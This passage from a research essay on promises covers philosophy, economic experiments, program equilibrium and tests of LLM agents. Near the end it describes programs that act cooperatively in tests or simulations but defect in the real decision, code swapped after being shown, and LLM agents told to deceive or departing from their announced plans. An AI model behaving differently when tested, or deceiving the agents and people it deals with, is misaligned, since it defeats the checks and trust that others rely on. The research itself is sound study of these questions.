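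Owens defends his condition with the story of a man who goes through a wedding ceremony with an old flame, believing that she is standing in for his fiancée at a rehearsal. To everyone else, he seems to be binding himself. But he doesn't mean to, and Owens thinks he is free to marry his fiancée the next day.

A liar meets the condition. He intends to take on the duty, because that is how he deceives people, but he doesn't intend to carry it out. So if Kavka is right that a clear-headed, selfish farmer can't sincerely intend to help tomorrow, the farmer's promise would be insincere but would still bind him.

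Liberman thinks Owens asks for too much. Someone who borrows his brother's baseball glove may promise to look after it just to reassure his brother. He foresees that the promise will give him a duty, but that isn't his aim. Liberman suggests that even a person who doesn't believe in moral duties might promise sincerely.

Children come to understand promises gradually, and some researchers think they don't fully understand them until they are nine or even eleven. Thomas Lyon, whose work Shiffrin cites, found some evidence that by six most children who hadn't been mistreated understood the difference between "I will" and "I promise", while mistreated children were a year or two behind. Shiffrin thinks children are eager to make promises because it lets them act as responsible people whom others need. *Promising by Right* borrows a similar idea from Nietzsche, that a promisor claims the right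 to "stand security" for himself.

Friedrich and Southwood apply their theory to Hume's farmers. If each farmer is open to reasons besides self-interest, such as not wanting to betray someone's trust, they can make promises. If both care only about themselves and know it, neither has any basis for trust, and promising is pointless or impossible. The second farmer then could not be guilty of breaking a promise, because he would never have made one. On Owens's theory, he can still promise as long as he understands what it is to take on a duty. He wrongs his neighbour if he breaks that promise, although the neighbour would be just as unwise to count on him.

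## Do people keep promises that nobody enforces?

Two farmers who care only about corn can't trust each other's promises, but real people may care about other things. To test whether people keep promises that nobody enforces, economists have strangers play games much like the harvest game for money. The players stay anonymous and meet only once, so nobody can sue or retaliate over a broken promise, or tell others who broke it.

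### Rolling a die

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, ran the best-known of these games with students in Santa Barbara. The first player can stay out, which gives each player $5, or go in. If she goes in, the second player can keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or he can take $10 and roll a die for her. She gets $12 unless the die comes up 1, so a roll pays her $10 on average. If she gets nothing, she can't tell whether he refused to roll or the die came up 1.

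The second player gains $4 by refusing to roll. The first player expects to gain by going in only if she thinks he is more likely than not to roll, so two selfish players would end with $5 each.

Without messages, 56 per cent of first players went in, and 44 per cent of second players chose to roll if their partner had gone in. In sessions where the second player could first write his partner a note, 74 per cent went in and 67 per cent chose to roll, and the share of pairs who did both rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Notes had a similar effect when staying out paid each player $7, although both players cooperated less in that version.

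When only the first player could write, 39 per cent of second players rolled, which was no improvement. So contact alone doesn't seem to be enough, and it matters that the writer is the person who will face the temptation.

Across both versions, 48 second players promised to roll or said they would, and 79 per cent rolled. Of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing, 33 per cent did.

### Guilt aversion

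Charness and Dufwenberg explain these results by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than one thinks they expect. In the harvest game, suppose the second farmer thinks his neighbour puts the chance of being repaid at *q*. Once the neighbour has helped, the neighbour expects −1 + 3*q* on average but gets −1 if the second farmer stays at home, a shortfall of 3*q*. If the second farmer's guilt is worth half of that shortfall, staying at home gives him 1.5*q* in guilt and saves him 1 in labour, so he helps if *q* is above two thirds. If his promise raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, his guilt at staying at home rises from 0.75 to 1.2, and he helps.

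On this theory, a promise works by changing what the promisor thinks the promisee expects. To test it, Charness and Dufwenberg asked players to make guesses after everyone had chosen, and paid for good ones. First players guessed what share of second players had chosen to roll. Second players guessed the average answer of the first players who had gone in. In the $5 game with notes from second players, the second players who rolled guessed 73 per cent on average, and those who didn't guessed 45 per cent.

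That fits the theory of guilt aversion, but someone who was going to roll anyway may assume that other people expect it of him. Promises also make it hard to tell guilt aversion from a plain preference for keeping one's word, because a man who promises to roll raises his partner's expectations and would also break his word by refusing.

### Somebody else's promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these two motives by switching participants' partners. In pairs, 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchanged short messages before they knew which of them would choose. A random draw then picked one student in each pair to choose between keeping €14 and taking €10 while rolling the die for the other.

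Before the choice, the computer gave half of the choosers a new partner, who had been chatting with someone else. The new partner didn't know about the switch, but the chooser did and could read the new partner's earlier conversation. So a new partner who had received a promise from someone else had the same reason to expect a roll as the chooser's original partner.

In Vanberg's experiment, choosers who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54 per cent of the time for a new partner who had received somebody else's promise. Their beliefs about what these partners expected were not significantly different, so choosers who cared only about their partners' expectations would have treated the two alike. When the new partner had received no promise, choosers thought she expected less, yet they still rolled 52 per cent of the time. Vanberg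 concludes that people prefer to keep their own promises, whatever the other person expects.

### A promise that may be impossible to keep

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, point out that Vanberg's switch also breaks the link between the person who made the promise and the person who expects something. People may care much more about expectations they created themselves than about those somebody else created. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore kept each pair together and varied the expectations.

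In one experiment, 280 students in Los Angeles played a game in which one player sent a message and the other decided whether to stay in. One of two random devices then determined whether the sender could give his partner anything. The reliable device let him give five times in six, and the unreliable one once in six. Both players knew which device they had, but only the sender knew whether he could give when he made his choice. If he could, he chose among five amounts from nothing to $12, and giving the full amount cost him $4.

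Each sender said how much he would give with each device if he could. Senders who had made a promise gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. The difference was statistically significant, so expectations seem to matter to people who have made a promise.

But partners' expectations don't seem to matter very much. Promisors estimated that their partners expected $7.18 on average with the reliable device and only $1.28 with the unreliable one. That is a drop of $5.90, yet giving fell by only 60 cents. Even with the unreliable device, promisors gave over half of the maximum. Some of that was probably ordinary generosity, since people who hadn't promised anything gave about $4.50.

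The device made no significant difference among people who had made no promise. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that guilt aversion applies only when a person's own promise supports the expectation they would disappoint. This would explain Vanberg's result, because his choosers hadn't made the promises their new partners were relying on.

The evidence for the condition is weaker than the evidence that expectations matter. Players chose whether to promise, so those who did may already have been more sensitive to other people's expectations. The device also didn't have a significantly larger effect on promisors than on people who sent messages without a promise. And because everyone answered for both devices, some may have felt they should give two different answers.

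### The same switch in Rome

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, noticed that Vanberg had changed the original game in two ways. His players wrote to each other, and either could turn out to be the one with the choice. They tried his partner switch with 226 students in Rome, using the Santa Barbara game, in which the second player sends a single message and is the only one with anything to promise.

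| Who the promisor was paired with | Rolled in Jena (both players wrote) | Rolled in Rome (one player wrote) |
|---|---|---|
| The person he had promised | 73% | 74% |
| Someone who had received another player's promise | 54% | 70% |
| Someone who had received no promise | 52% | 59% |

In an experiment in Rome, people who had made a promise treated a stranger who had received someone else's promise about as well as the person they had made their own promise to, and treated a stranger who had received no promise significantly worse. Their behavior depended on the other person's expectations rather than on who had made the promise, which is the opposite of what Vanberg found. Conditional guilt aversion doesn't explain this result either, because the promisors had not created the strangers' expectations.

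Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the students in Jena were making informal agreements ("I'll roll if you will") and that people care about honouring an agreement for its own sake. A one-sided promise may work mainly through the expectations it creates. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and they accept that cultural differences between the two groups of students might also be responsible. It isn't obvious which experiment is the better guide to the harvest game, because only the second farmer has a promise to keep, but he makes it as his half of a bargain.

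### Motives and duties

These experiments measure people's motives rather than their obligations, but they can show which theories of the duty to keep promises match how people treat promises.

Vanberg's result is compatible with Scanlon's account, which bases the duty to keep a promise on an expectation that the promisor creates. Scanlon's Principle F covers only assurances that the promisor gave himself, so a chooser in Jena owed nothing under it to a new partner. Owens and Shiffrin, who think the promise itself creates the duty, would also say that the chooser owed the new partner nothing. The result counts only against the simpler idea that people want to meet expectations no matter who caused them.

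A promise that the promisee doesn't believe is a better test, since Scanlon thinks it creates no duty under Principle F. In *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019) asked people online to imagine that they had talked to a seller about buying something from her for $100 after a trip. In some versions they had promised to buy it, and in others they had said that they planned to but couldn't promise. The versions also differed in how sure the seller was that they would buy. Another seller then offered them the same thing for $85. Each person saw one version and rated how likely they were to go to the cheaper seller. Among those who had understood the story, the average chance of buying from the first seller was as follows.

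| What the first seller believes | After a promise | After "I can't promise" |
|---|---|---|
| Sure they won't buy from her | 37% | 10% |
| Thinks there is an even chance | 50% | 21% |
| Sure they will buy from her | 67% | 30% |

A promise made people more willing to pay the seller the extra $15, even when she was sure they wouldn't, as we would expect if they think a promise binds by itself. Her expectations also affected people who hadn't promised, though somewhat less than those who had. So people seem to have all of these motives at once, and no single theory describes them completely.

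However, nobody in this study had to spend any money. People who said they couldn't promise had also explicitly kept their options open, so some of the difference may come from that warning and not from the promise.

### Do promises change people or reveal them?

People who promise to cooperate may do so more often just because cooperative people tend to make promises. Ismayilov and Potters (*Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, 2016) found that players who wrote a promise were more trustworthy than those who didn't, even when nobody delivered the message. In sessions where players could communicate but not make promises, average cooperation was no lower than when promises were allowed. They conclude that promises don't make people trustworthy.

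This is a reason for caution about the gap between 79 and 33 per cent in Santa Barbara, but it doesn't explain Vanberg's result as easily. The people he compared had all promised to roll, and a computer randomly gave some of them new partners. Those still paired with the person they had promised rolled more often. So making a promise to someone does seem to change how people treat that person, at least after an exchange of messages.

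It may not matter to the first farmer whether a promise changes his neighbour or only reveals what the neighbour is like, since either would give the farmer a reason to help. But a promise can reveal something only if some of the people who plan to cheat don't make it. In Santa Barbara, 43 of the 91 second players who could write a note didn't promise to roll, and most of those 43 didn't roll. If they had been purely selfish, they would all have promised, because they had nothing to lose by it and would have wanted to be believed.

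A Dutch television show in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma supplies similar evidence with much more money at stake. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, found that 40 per cent of contestants volunteered a promise to cooperate. They were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who didn't volunteer one. But promises that contestants made only because the presenter had asked did not predict whether they would cooperate. Many people who are willing to lie in answer to a question seem reluctant to volunteer a lie.

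### Talking face to face for large sums

Experiments in which strangers exchange written notes probably understate how much talking can help. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's summary of David Sally's 1995 review, which covered experiments from 1958 to 1992, talking face to face raised cooperation in one-shot games by more than 45 percentage points on average. In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), Daniel Balliet put the average effect of communication at about one standard deviation. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. These figures cover all kinds of talk, including discussion of what the game is about, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from promises.

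At the end of each episode of the British television show *Golden Balls*, the last two contestants played for a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. They could talk face to face and make promises for a short time before each secretly chose "split" or "steal". If both split, they shared the money equally. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?*, Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied the choices of 574 contestants and found that 53 per cent split.

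Contestants were most likely to split when the jackpot was small by the show's standards, and the share who split levelled off at about 45 per cent for medium and large sums. If an opponent has a 45 per cent chance of splitting a $20,000 jackpot, stealing earns $9,000 on average and splitting earns $4,500. Almost half of the contestants therefore gave up a substantial expected gain.

However, the contestants weren't anonymous, and some may have split because they didn't want millions of viewers to see them steal. A contestant whose opponent steals goes home with nothing whether they split or steal, so someone who expected to be cheated could split and look honest without losing any money.

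A contestant's promise to split was a strong sign that she would. But van den Assem and colleagues found little evidence that contestants were more likely to split with an opponent who could be expected to split. In this game, a contestant who trusts her opponent's promise can either share the money or take all of it.

The wording of the promise matters too. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh and colleagues (2019) sorted contestants' statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. "I will split" is both. "I'll split if you do" is conditional, and "I'd be happy to go home with half" only implies a promise. They expected people who plan to steal but dislike lying to choose words they could later claim were true. Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were indeed less likely to split. They therefore think listeners can judge a promise partly by how much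 room it leaves for reinterpretation. The first farmer could ask his neighbour to say plainly that he will come tomorrow, though the Dutch show suggests that a promise he has to ask for may be less reliable.

### Five people in a row

In most of these experiments, one person has to trust only one other. Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, tested promises in a chain of five players, using a version of the centipede game. The players take turns choosing whether to pass or take. The game ends when someone takes. The taker gets 10 points if first in line, 20 if second, and so on up to 50, and everyone else gets 5. If all five pass, each gets 30.

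The last player gets 50 by taking and 30 by passing, so by backward induction selfish players would end the game at the first move, with the first player taking 10.

In October 2025, 3,003 people in the United States played this game online, with each point worth 5 pence. In one condition, players couldn't communicate. In the other three, every player after the first could send the player just before them a promise either to pass or to take. Sending a promise was compulsory in one of these conditions, optional in another, and optional in the third but at a cost of 5 points.

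| Condition | Promised to pass | Passed, among those who promised to | Passed, among all players | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 61% | 7.2% |
| Compulsory, free | 81% | 78% | 69% | 14.6% |
| Voluntary, free | 60% | 81% | 64% | 10.4% |
| Voluntary, 5 points | 27% | 82% | 60% | 7.6% |

In all three conditions, about four in five people who promised to pass did pass. Players who received such a promise were also about as likely to pass in one condition as in another. Casal and colleagues had predicted that a promise would have a greater effect if the sender could have kept quiet, and a greater effect still if he had paid to make it. The conditions differed mainly in how many people promised.

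Only compulsory promises raised cooperation significantly above the level without messages. Casal and colleagues think that having to take a position leads some people to promise and then keep their word. That may be right, but players did not pass significantly more often with compulsory promises than with free voluntary ones. Even in the best condition, a chain of five had only about a one-in-seven chance of reaching the end, because any player can stop it by taking.

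When contestants on the Dutch show made promises because the presenter asked, those promises were no evidence of what they would do. In the centipede game, among players who had to send a message, 78 per cent of those who promised to pass did so, as did 28 per cent of those who promised to take. One possible reason for the difference between the show and the game is that it is easier to admit to selfish plans online than in a television studio. Nearly a fifth of the players who had to send a message openly said that they would take, so the other players could still learn something from a promise to pass. The stakes were also far smaller, since the last player gained only £1 by breaking a promise to pass.

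## Can programs that read each other's code bind themselves?

The players in these experiments had to judge a promise by its wording and by what they knew of people. Even Gauthier's constrained maximisers could read each other's dispositions only in part. With a computer program, the other side can read the code and see the exact rule it follows. Suppose our two farmers leave tomorrow's decision to programs and exchange the code tonight.

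A program can easily bind the promisor when the farmers act in turn, as in Hume's example. Only the second farmer, who makes the promise, has to publish a program, with the rule "If my neighbour has helped me, help him". As long as nobody can change it overnight, the first farmer reads it and helps, the second helps in return, and both get 2.

Commitment is harder when both farmers act at the same time, because neither program can wait to see what the other does. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then chooses its player's move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player could gain by submitting a different program. As before, each farmer gets 2 if both help and 0 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 3.

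### Helping only an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program can therefore be written to help if the other program's text is identical to its own, and to stay at home otherwise.

If both farmers submit this program, the texts match, so both programs help and each farmer gets 2. If one farmer submits anything else, his neighbour's program stays at home. He then gets 0 if his own program also stays at home and −1 if it helps, so he loses at least 2 by switching. Withholding help is the dominant strategy in the ordinary simultaneous game, but here a farmer who switches to a program that withholds help also causes his neighbour's program to withhold it.

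*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites works by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) that contain the same program and were published before the idea had its name.

The farmers have to submit exactly the same text, which they can arrange by talking. One farmer shows his neighbour a program and says he will submit it. If the neighbour believes him and submits it too, the farmer does best to keep his word, so the message is self-committing. He would gain nothing by lying, because the neighbour's program keeps the neighbour at home unless the two texts match. The second farmer's bare promise, by contrast, was not self-committing, and he could gain by lying.

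Without such a conversation, the arrangement is very fragile. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space in the code is enough to break it. An equivalent wording, such as "if the programs differ, stay at home, otherwise help", also breaks it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores. In each case, two farmers who both meant to cooperate get 0.

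### Proving that the other program will help

A sturdier program would look at what the other program does and ignore how its code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proposed a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will help it. If it finds one, it helps; otherwise it stays at home. Later writers call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

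Two DupocBots will help each other, even though each helps only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, if a formal system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. A reliable system proves only truths, so that conditional is true for every P, but the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway.

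Let P be the statement that both programs help. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other helps, and so will help. We can prove this implication from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem P is provable.

The proof of the theorem is short enough to go through for this case. Let S be the sentence "If this sentence is provable, both programs help". (Logicians have a standard method of writing such sentences in arithmetic.)

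1. Suppose S is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S is provable. Combining that with S itself gives a proof that both programs help.
2. If there is a proof that both programs help, each program finds it and helps.
3. Therefore, if S is provable, both programs help. But that is exactly what S states, so we have just proved S.
4. Since S is provable, both programs help.

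Neither program runs the other, so there is no endless loop. Each looks for a finite proof about the other's code, and adding a space or a comment to that code doesn't affect whether the proof exists.

A real program can't search forever. Critch showed that the argument still works if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. The two programs can have different limits.

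DupocBot is also safe to submit. If the formal system proves only true statements, DupocBot never helps a program that won't help it, so no other program can get more than 2 against it. Two DupocBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

DupocBot helps a program that always helps, although a selfish farmer would rather it stayed at home and got 3. Bárász and his colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which helps only after a further proof that the other program would stay at home against one that never helps. PrudentBot therefore stays at home against a program that always helps, and gets the 3.

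*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a variant by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. Their program looks for a proof that if it helps, the other program will too. This is easy to prove when the other program is a copy, because both halves of the statement then mean the same thing.

The outcome depends heavily on what a program tries to prove. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") helps unless it can prove that the other program will stay at home. Two CupodBots both stay at home, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. The argument above also works with "both programs stay at home" as P, because it doesn't depend on which outcome is better for the farmers.

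*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, previously an open problem. Swapping "help" and "stay at home" throughout either program's code produces the other program. The same swap turns any proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never helps a program that doesn't help it, so it stays at home and gets 3, while CupodBot helps and gets −1. The proof is for a specific formal system and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

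### Running the other program

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program that contains a large neural network, but you can still run it and see what it does. A farmer could submit a program that runs his neighbour's program, with his own as its input, and copies the result. But if both farmers do this, the programs call each other endlessly and never reach a decision.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that helps with a small probability ε without looking at the other's code, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them helps without looking. The program simulating it copies that move, and so on back up the chain, so both farmers always help.

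We can work out which values of ε are safe in the harvest game. Suppose a farmer's program faces this one and helps with probability *x*. His neighbour's program then helps with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. Receiving help is worth 3 and giving it costs 1, so he gets

3[ε + (1 − ε)*x*] − *x* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*x*.

This rises with *x* as long as ε is below 2/3, so his best program always helps. At 2/3 he is indifferent, and above that he does better to stay at home and accept the unconditional help.

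At the lower end, any ε above zero is enough, and only one of the two programs needs it. A smaller ε reduces what a cheat can gain but makes the calculation take longer.

| ε | Payoff from always helping | Payoff from always staying at home | Average number of simulations in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.03 | 99 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with a simulation in place of the previous round. The chance 1 − ε of a further simulation corresponds to the continuation probability δ. This chance must be at least 1/3, which is also the lowest δ at which grim trigger keeps two neighbours cooperating.

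The method works only if a program can't tell a simulation from the real decision. A program that could tell the difference would help in simulations and stay at home in the real decision, and its owner would get 3.

Oesterheld's later note shows that the simulating program and DupocBot cooperate with each other. If DupocBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to cooperate too, either outright or by copying DupocBot's move, which is all Löb's argument needs. Two farmers who have never spoken could therefore choose quite different methods and still bring the harvest in. The exact-copy program defects against both.

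With three farmers, a program that simulates both neighbours starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. This is more than one if ε is below a half, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Simulating only one neighbour, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. If that neighbour stays at home in the simulation, he may be cheating or punishing the third farmer, and the simulation doesn't show which.

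Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, get round this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many rounds are simulated, and each simulated program receives a shortened list, so it has fewer rounds left to simulate. This can support any outcome that gives every player more than the others could hold that player to. They prove that simulation can't support every such outcome without shared random numbers.

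### Threats and bad bargains

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. Any set of payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their moves independently is a program equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least their minimax payoff. The programs play the agreed moves if everyone has submitted the agreed code, and they punish anyone who hasn't. The result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but the game is played only once.

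It also has the same drawback of allowing too much. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other does so 60 per cent of the time. In the harvest game this gives the first player 0.8 and the second 2.4. The first player accepts because the second's program will never help him on any other terms. The second could help as little as just over a third of the time, and the first would still do better to accept than to refuse.

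Programs can also make threats credible, including the farmer's bluff about trampling his neighbour's field. Suppose the farmer submits a program that stays at home if his neighbour's program helps and sends a machine to trample the field if it doesn't. The neighbour gets −1 by helping and −2 by refusing, so he does best to submit a program that helps. By Gauthier's test, the farmer should keep a promise of this kind but drop the threat, whereas a program carries out either.

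The neighbour can use the same power to defend himself. If he submits a program that stays at home whatever the threat, a farmer who expects this does better not to threaten, since the trampling would only leave him worse off. Giving in and holding out are both equilibria, so the outcome depends largely on who publishes his code first.

Staying at home is also still an equilibrium. If one farmer submits a program that never helps, his neighbour can't do better than to submit one too. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, and gave them the payoffs of the harvest game. The equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, neither cooperates and both get 0. In the third, each player picks a program at random from the same three, and both cooperate 11 times in 18 and average 1.5 each.

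They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every starting mixture they tried ended in full cooperation, but other sets of programs could behave differently. In a library of ten programs, 2.5 per cent of the starting mixtures did not end in full cooperation.

### When the code is only partly visible

Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency, in which a program receives only a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. Their version of DupocBot helps if the programs that would provably help it have a combined probability of at least α. A higher α makes it more cautious.

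They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where a program gets no information about which program it faces, to 1, where it can identify the other program exactly. With the same eight programs, full cooperation became possible abruptly once transparency reached a threshold. For α = 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual refusal. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. For α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14. These figures are for information about how the other program behaves. With information about how similar the programs' code was, the threshold for α = 0.5 was 0.07. For α = 1, full cooperation required complete transparency.

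How sharp these thresholds are depends partly on an assumption about the length of certain proofs, which nobody has proved or disproved. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears when transparency is high, but not at one clear point. The exact numbers are also specific to these eight programs. More generally, it seems likely that two players can cooperate without seeing everything, and that more cautious players need to see more.

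### Language models as readers and authors

For a long time people played these games only on paper or with small programs written for tournaments. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, and another agent can't learn much by looking at them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents write their strategies as ordinary code and let large language models (LLMs) read it. No method can work out what every program will do, but a language model may judge well enough in most cases.

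Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They used 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read the code of each and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tried, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names and comments were removed, and 84 per cent when random strings also replaced all remaining names in the code.

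A reader who correctly judged 88 per cent of honest programs and 88 per cent of dishonest ones would trust honest programs about seven times as often as dishonest ones. In Hume's version of the harvest game, a ratio of one and a half is enough to make reliability worthwhile. The 88 per cent figure is probably too low for today's stronger models, but it might be too high for programs written to mislead a language model, which these were not.

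Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the agents submitted new programs that could read each other's code, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive where it helped.

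In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. All three kinds of agent (deceivers, non-deceivers and plain payoff-maximisers) earned most against agents that avoided deception. In a simulation of population change, a population of either deceivers or non-deceivers was stable. In the other game, where agents collect coins on a grid, plain payoff-maximisers replaced both.

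This is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it may seem. The programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs, similar to tit for tat, that respond to the opponent's past moves. Two such programs can cooperate over ten rounds without reading any code, so some of the cooperation probably came from repeated play.

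*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with short strategy documents in plain English. One player can split 60 units equally or keep them all, and a language model reads both players' documents and decides which he does. Each of nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. The winner was Mirror, which splits with any strategy that would split with it, and the strategy of always keeping everything came last. Two other language models gave the same answer as the first on 78 and 79 of the 81 decisions, so the result doesn't depend much on which model reads the documents.

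When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and keeping fit the document equally well. The language model chose sharing, and Glass attributes that to the model, since nothing in the strategy requires it. For DupocBot, Löb's theorem settles the same question. The payoffs also favoured cooperation, because receiving a share was worth about five times what the giver gave up, compared with three times in the harvest game. But everyone keeping everything is still an equilibrium here, as in the harvest game, because no player gains by changing alone.

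### Who guarantees that this is the code that runs?

All these results assume that the program a farmer shows is the one that decides for him. If he can show DupocBot to his neighbour but run a program that stays at home, he gets 3. His neighbour can work that out, so showing the code is only cheap talk.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each player can always replace his program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to his opponent. Then pure program equilibria can support only the pure equilibria of the original game. In the simultaneous harvest game, neither farmer helps.

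Even after testing the program, the neighbour still needs to know that it will run. If the program can distinguish the real occasion from the tests, it could help in a hundred test cases and still not help tomorrow.

The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose the neighbour's program has a chance *c* of detecting a swap before it acts, and stays at home if it detects one. A farmer who swaps his code then expects 3(1 − *c*), and an honest one gets 2. The farmer gains nothing by swapping if *c* is at least one third.

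Tennenholtz supplies the guarantee by having both programs run on a shared computer. He says the computer needn't carry out the chosen moves itself. But then something else must, because a farmer whose program has chosen "help" would still rather not help. Glass's tournament avoids this problem because the language model's decision determines who gets the money, and players can't change their minds afterwards.

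So readable programs remove only part of the need for an enforcer. Nobody has to judge whether a promise was broken, and the only punishment is that the other program doesn't cooperate. But a computer that runs both programs and carries out their moves does force the farmers to perform, and if it belongs to neither of them, it is an external enforcer. Its job is narrow, like the village miller's when he holds a deposit, and the farmers have to trust it as they would him.

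A smart contract, which is a program that a network of computers runs as published, spreads that trust over many machines. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts as something program games could describe. They suit promises to pay, because the network can move the money itself. The network can't harvest corn, and although the second farmer could have it hold a deposit of 1.5, somebody would still have to report whether he had come to work.

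## Do AI agents do what they announce to one another?

AI agents can make a deal without exchanging code by telling each other what they will do, as Hume's farmers did. Researchers have tested this with LLM agents, which are language models that take actions, such as making moves in a game or calling software tools, as well as producing text. The agents announce their plans in ordinary English, and nothing forces them to follow through.

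### Announcements that somebody else chose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine language models play six textbook games once each, in groups of three to five. In one of them, the diner's dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives the person who orders it 10 in enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. In a group of five, switching from cheap to expensive brings a player 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so everyone does better to order the expensive dish whatever the others do. But if they all order it, they get a net 2 each, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap one.

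The prompt contained the model's own public announcement and those of the other players, with instructions to maximise its payout, make its actual choice and briefly explain why. Across all models and games, the choice differed from the announcement 56.6 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash departed from its announcements most often (68 per cent) and the small model Qwen3-30B least often (29 per cent). Group size made hardly any difference.

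However, Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models, working through every combination so that each model faced the same temptations. The other players existed only as lines in the prompt, so there was nobody to let down. On most theories of promising, then, the models hadn't promised anything. Scanlon's promisor tries to assure another person, and Owens's promisor intends to take on a duty. A model that is told it has announced "cheap" has done neither.

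The 56.6 per cent is also hard to interpret because it partly measures how often the assigned announcement happened to differ from the most profitable move. In the diner's dilemma, half of the announcements are "cheap", so a player who ignored them and always ordered the expensive dish would depart from half. In the public goods game, players put between 0 and 5 tokens into a shared pool, and each does best by putting in nothing. A player who ignored the announcements and always did so would depart from five in six, or 83 per cent. Both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini departed from 50 per cent of announcements in the first game and 83 per cent in the second, whatever the size of the group. Some models did respond to the announcements. Qwen3-30B, for example, followed every one in the public goods game.

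Shi and colleagues argue that models which depart from announcements assigned to them would probably depart from their own as well. This isn't obvious, because people in Vanberg's experiment in Jena treated their own promises quite differently from promises somebody else had made.

### Who gains from the change

Departing from an announcement can be harmless or even helpful, so Shi and colleagues sort departures by whether the player gains and whether the group gains, assuming everyone else does what they announced. Several examples below come from a game in which three people fish in a lake. If they take more than 9 fish in total, the lake collapses and they all get nothing.

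| Type | The player | The group | Example | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Is no worse off | The others announced 8 fish in total and he announced 2. He takes 1, and the lake survives. | 73% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | He announced a cheap dish and orders an expensive one. | 38% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Gains | The others announced 8 fish in total and he announced 2. He takes none. | 28% |
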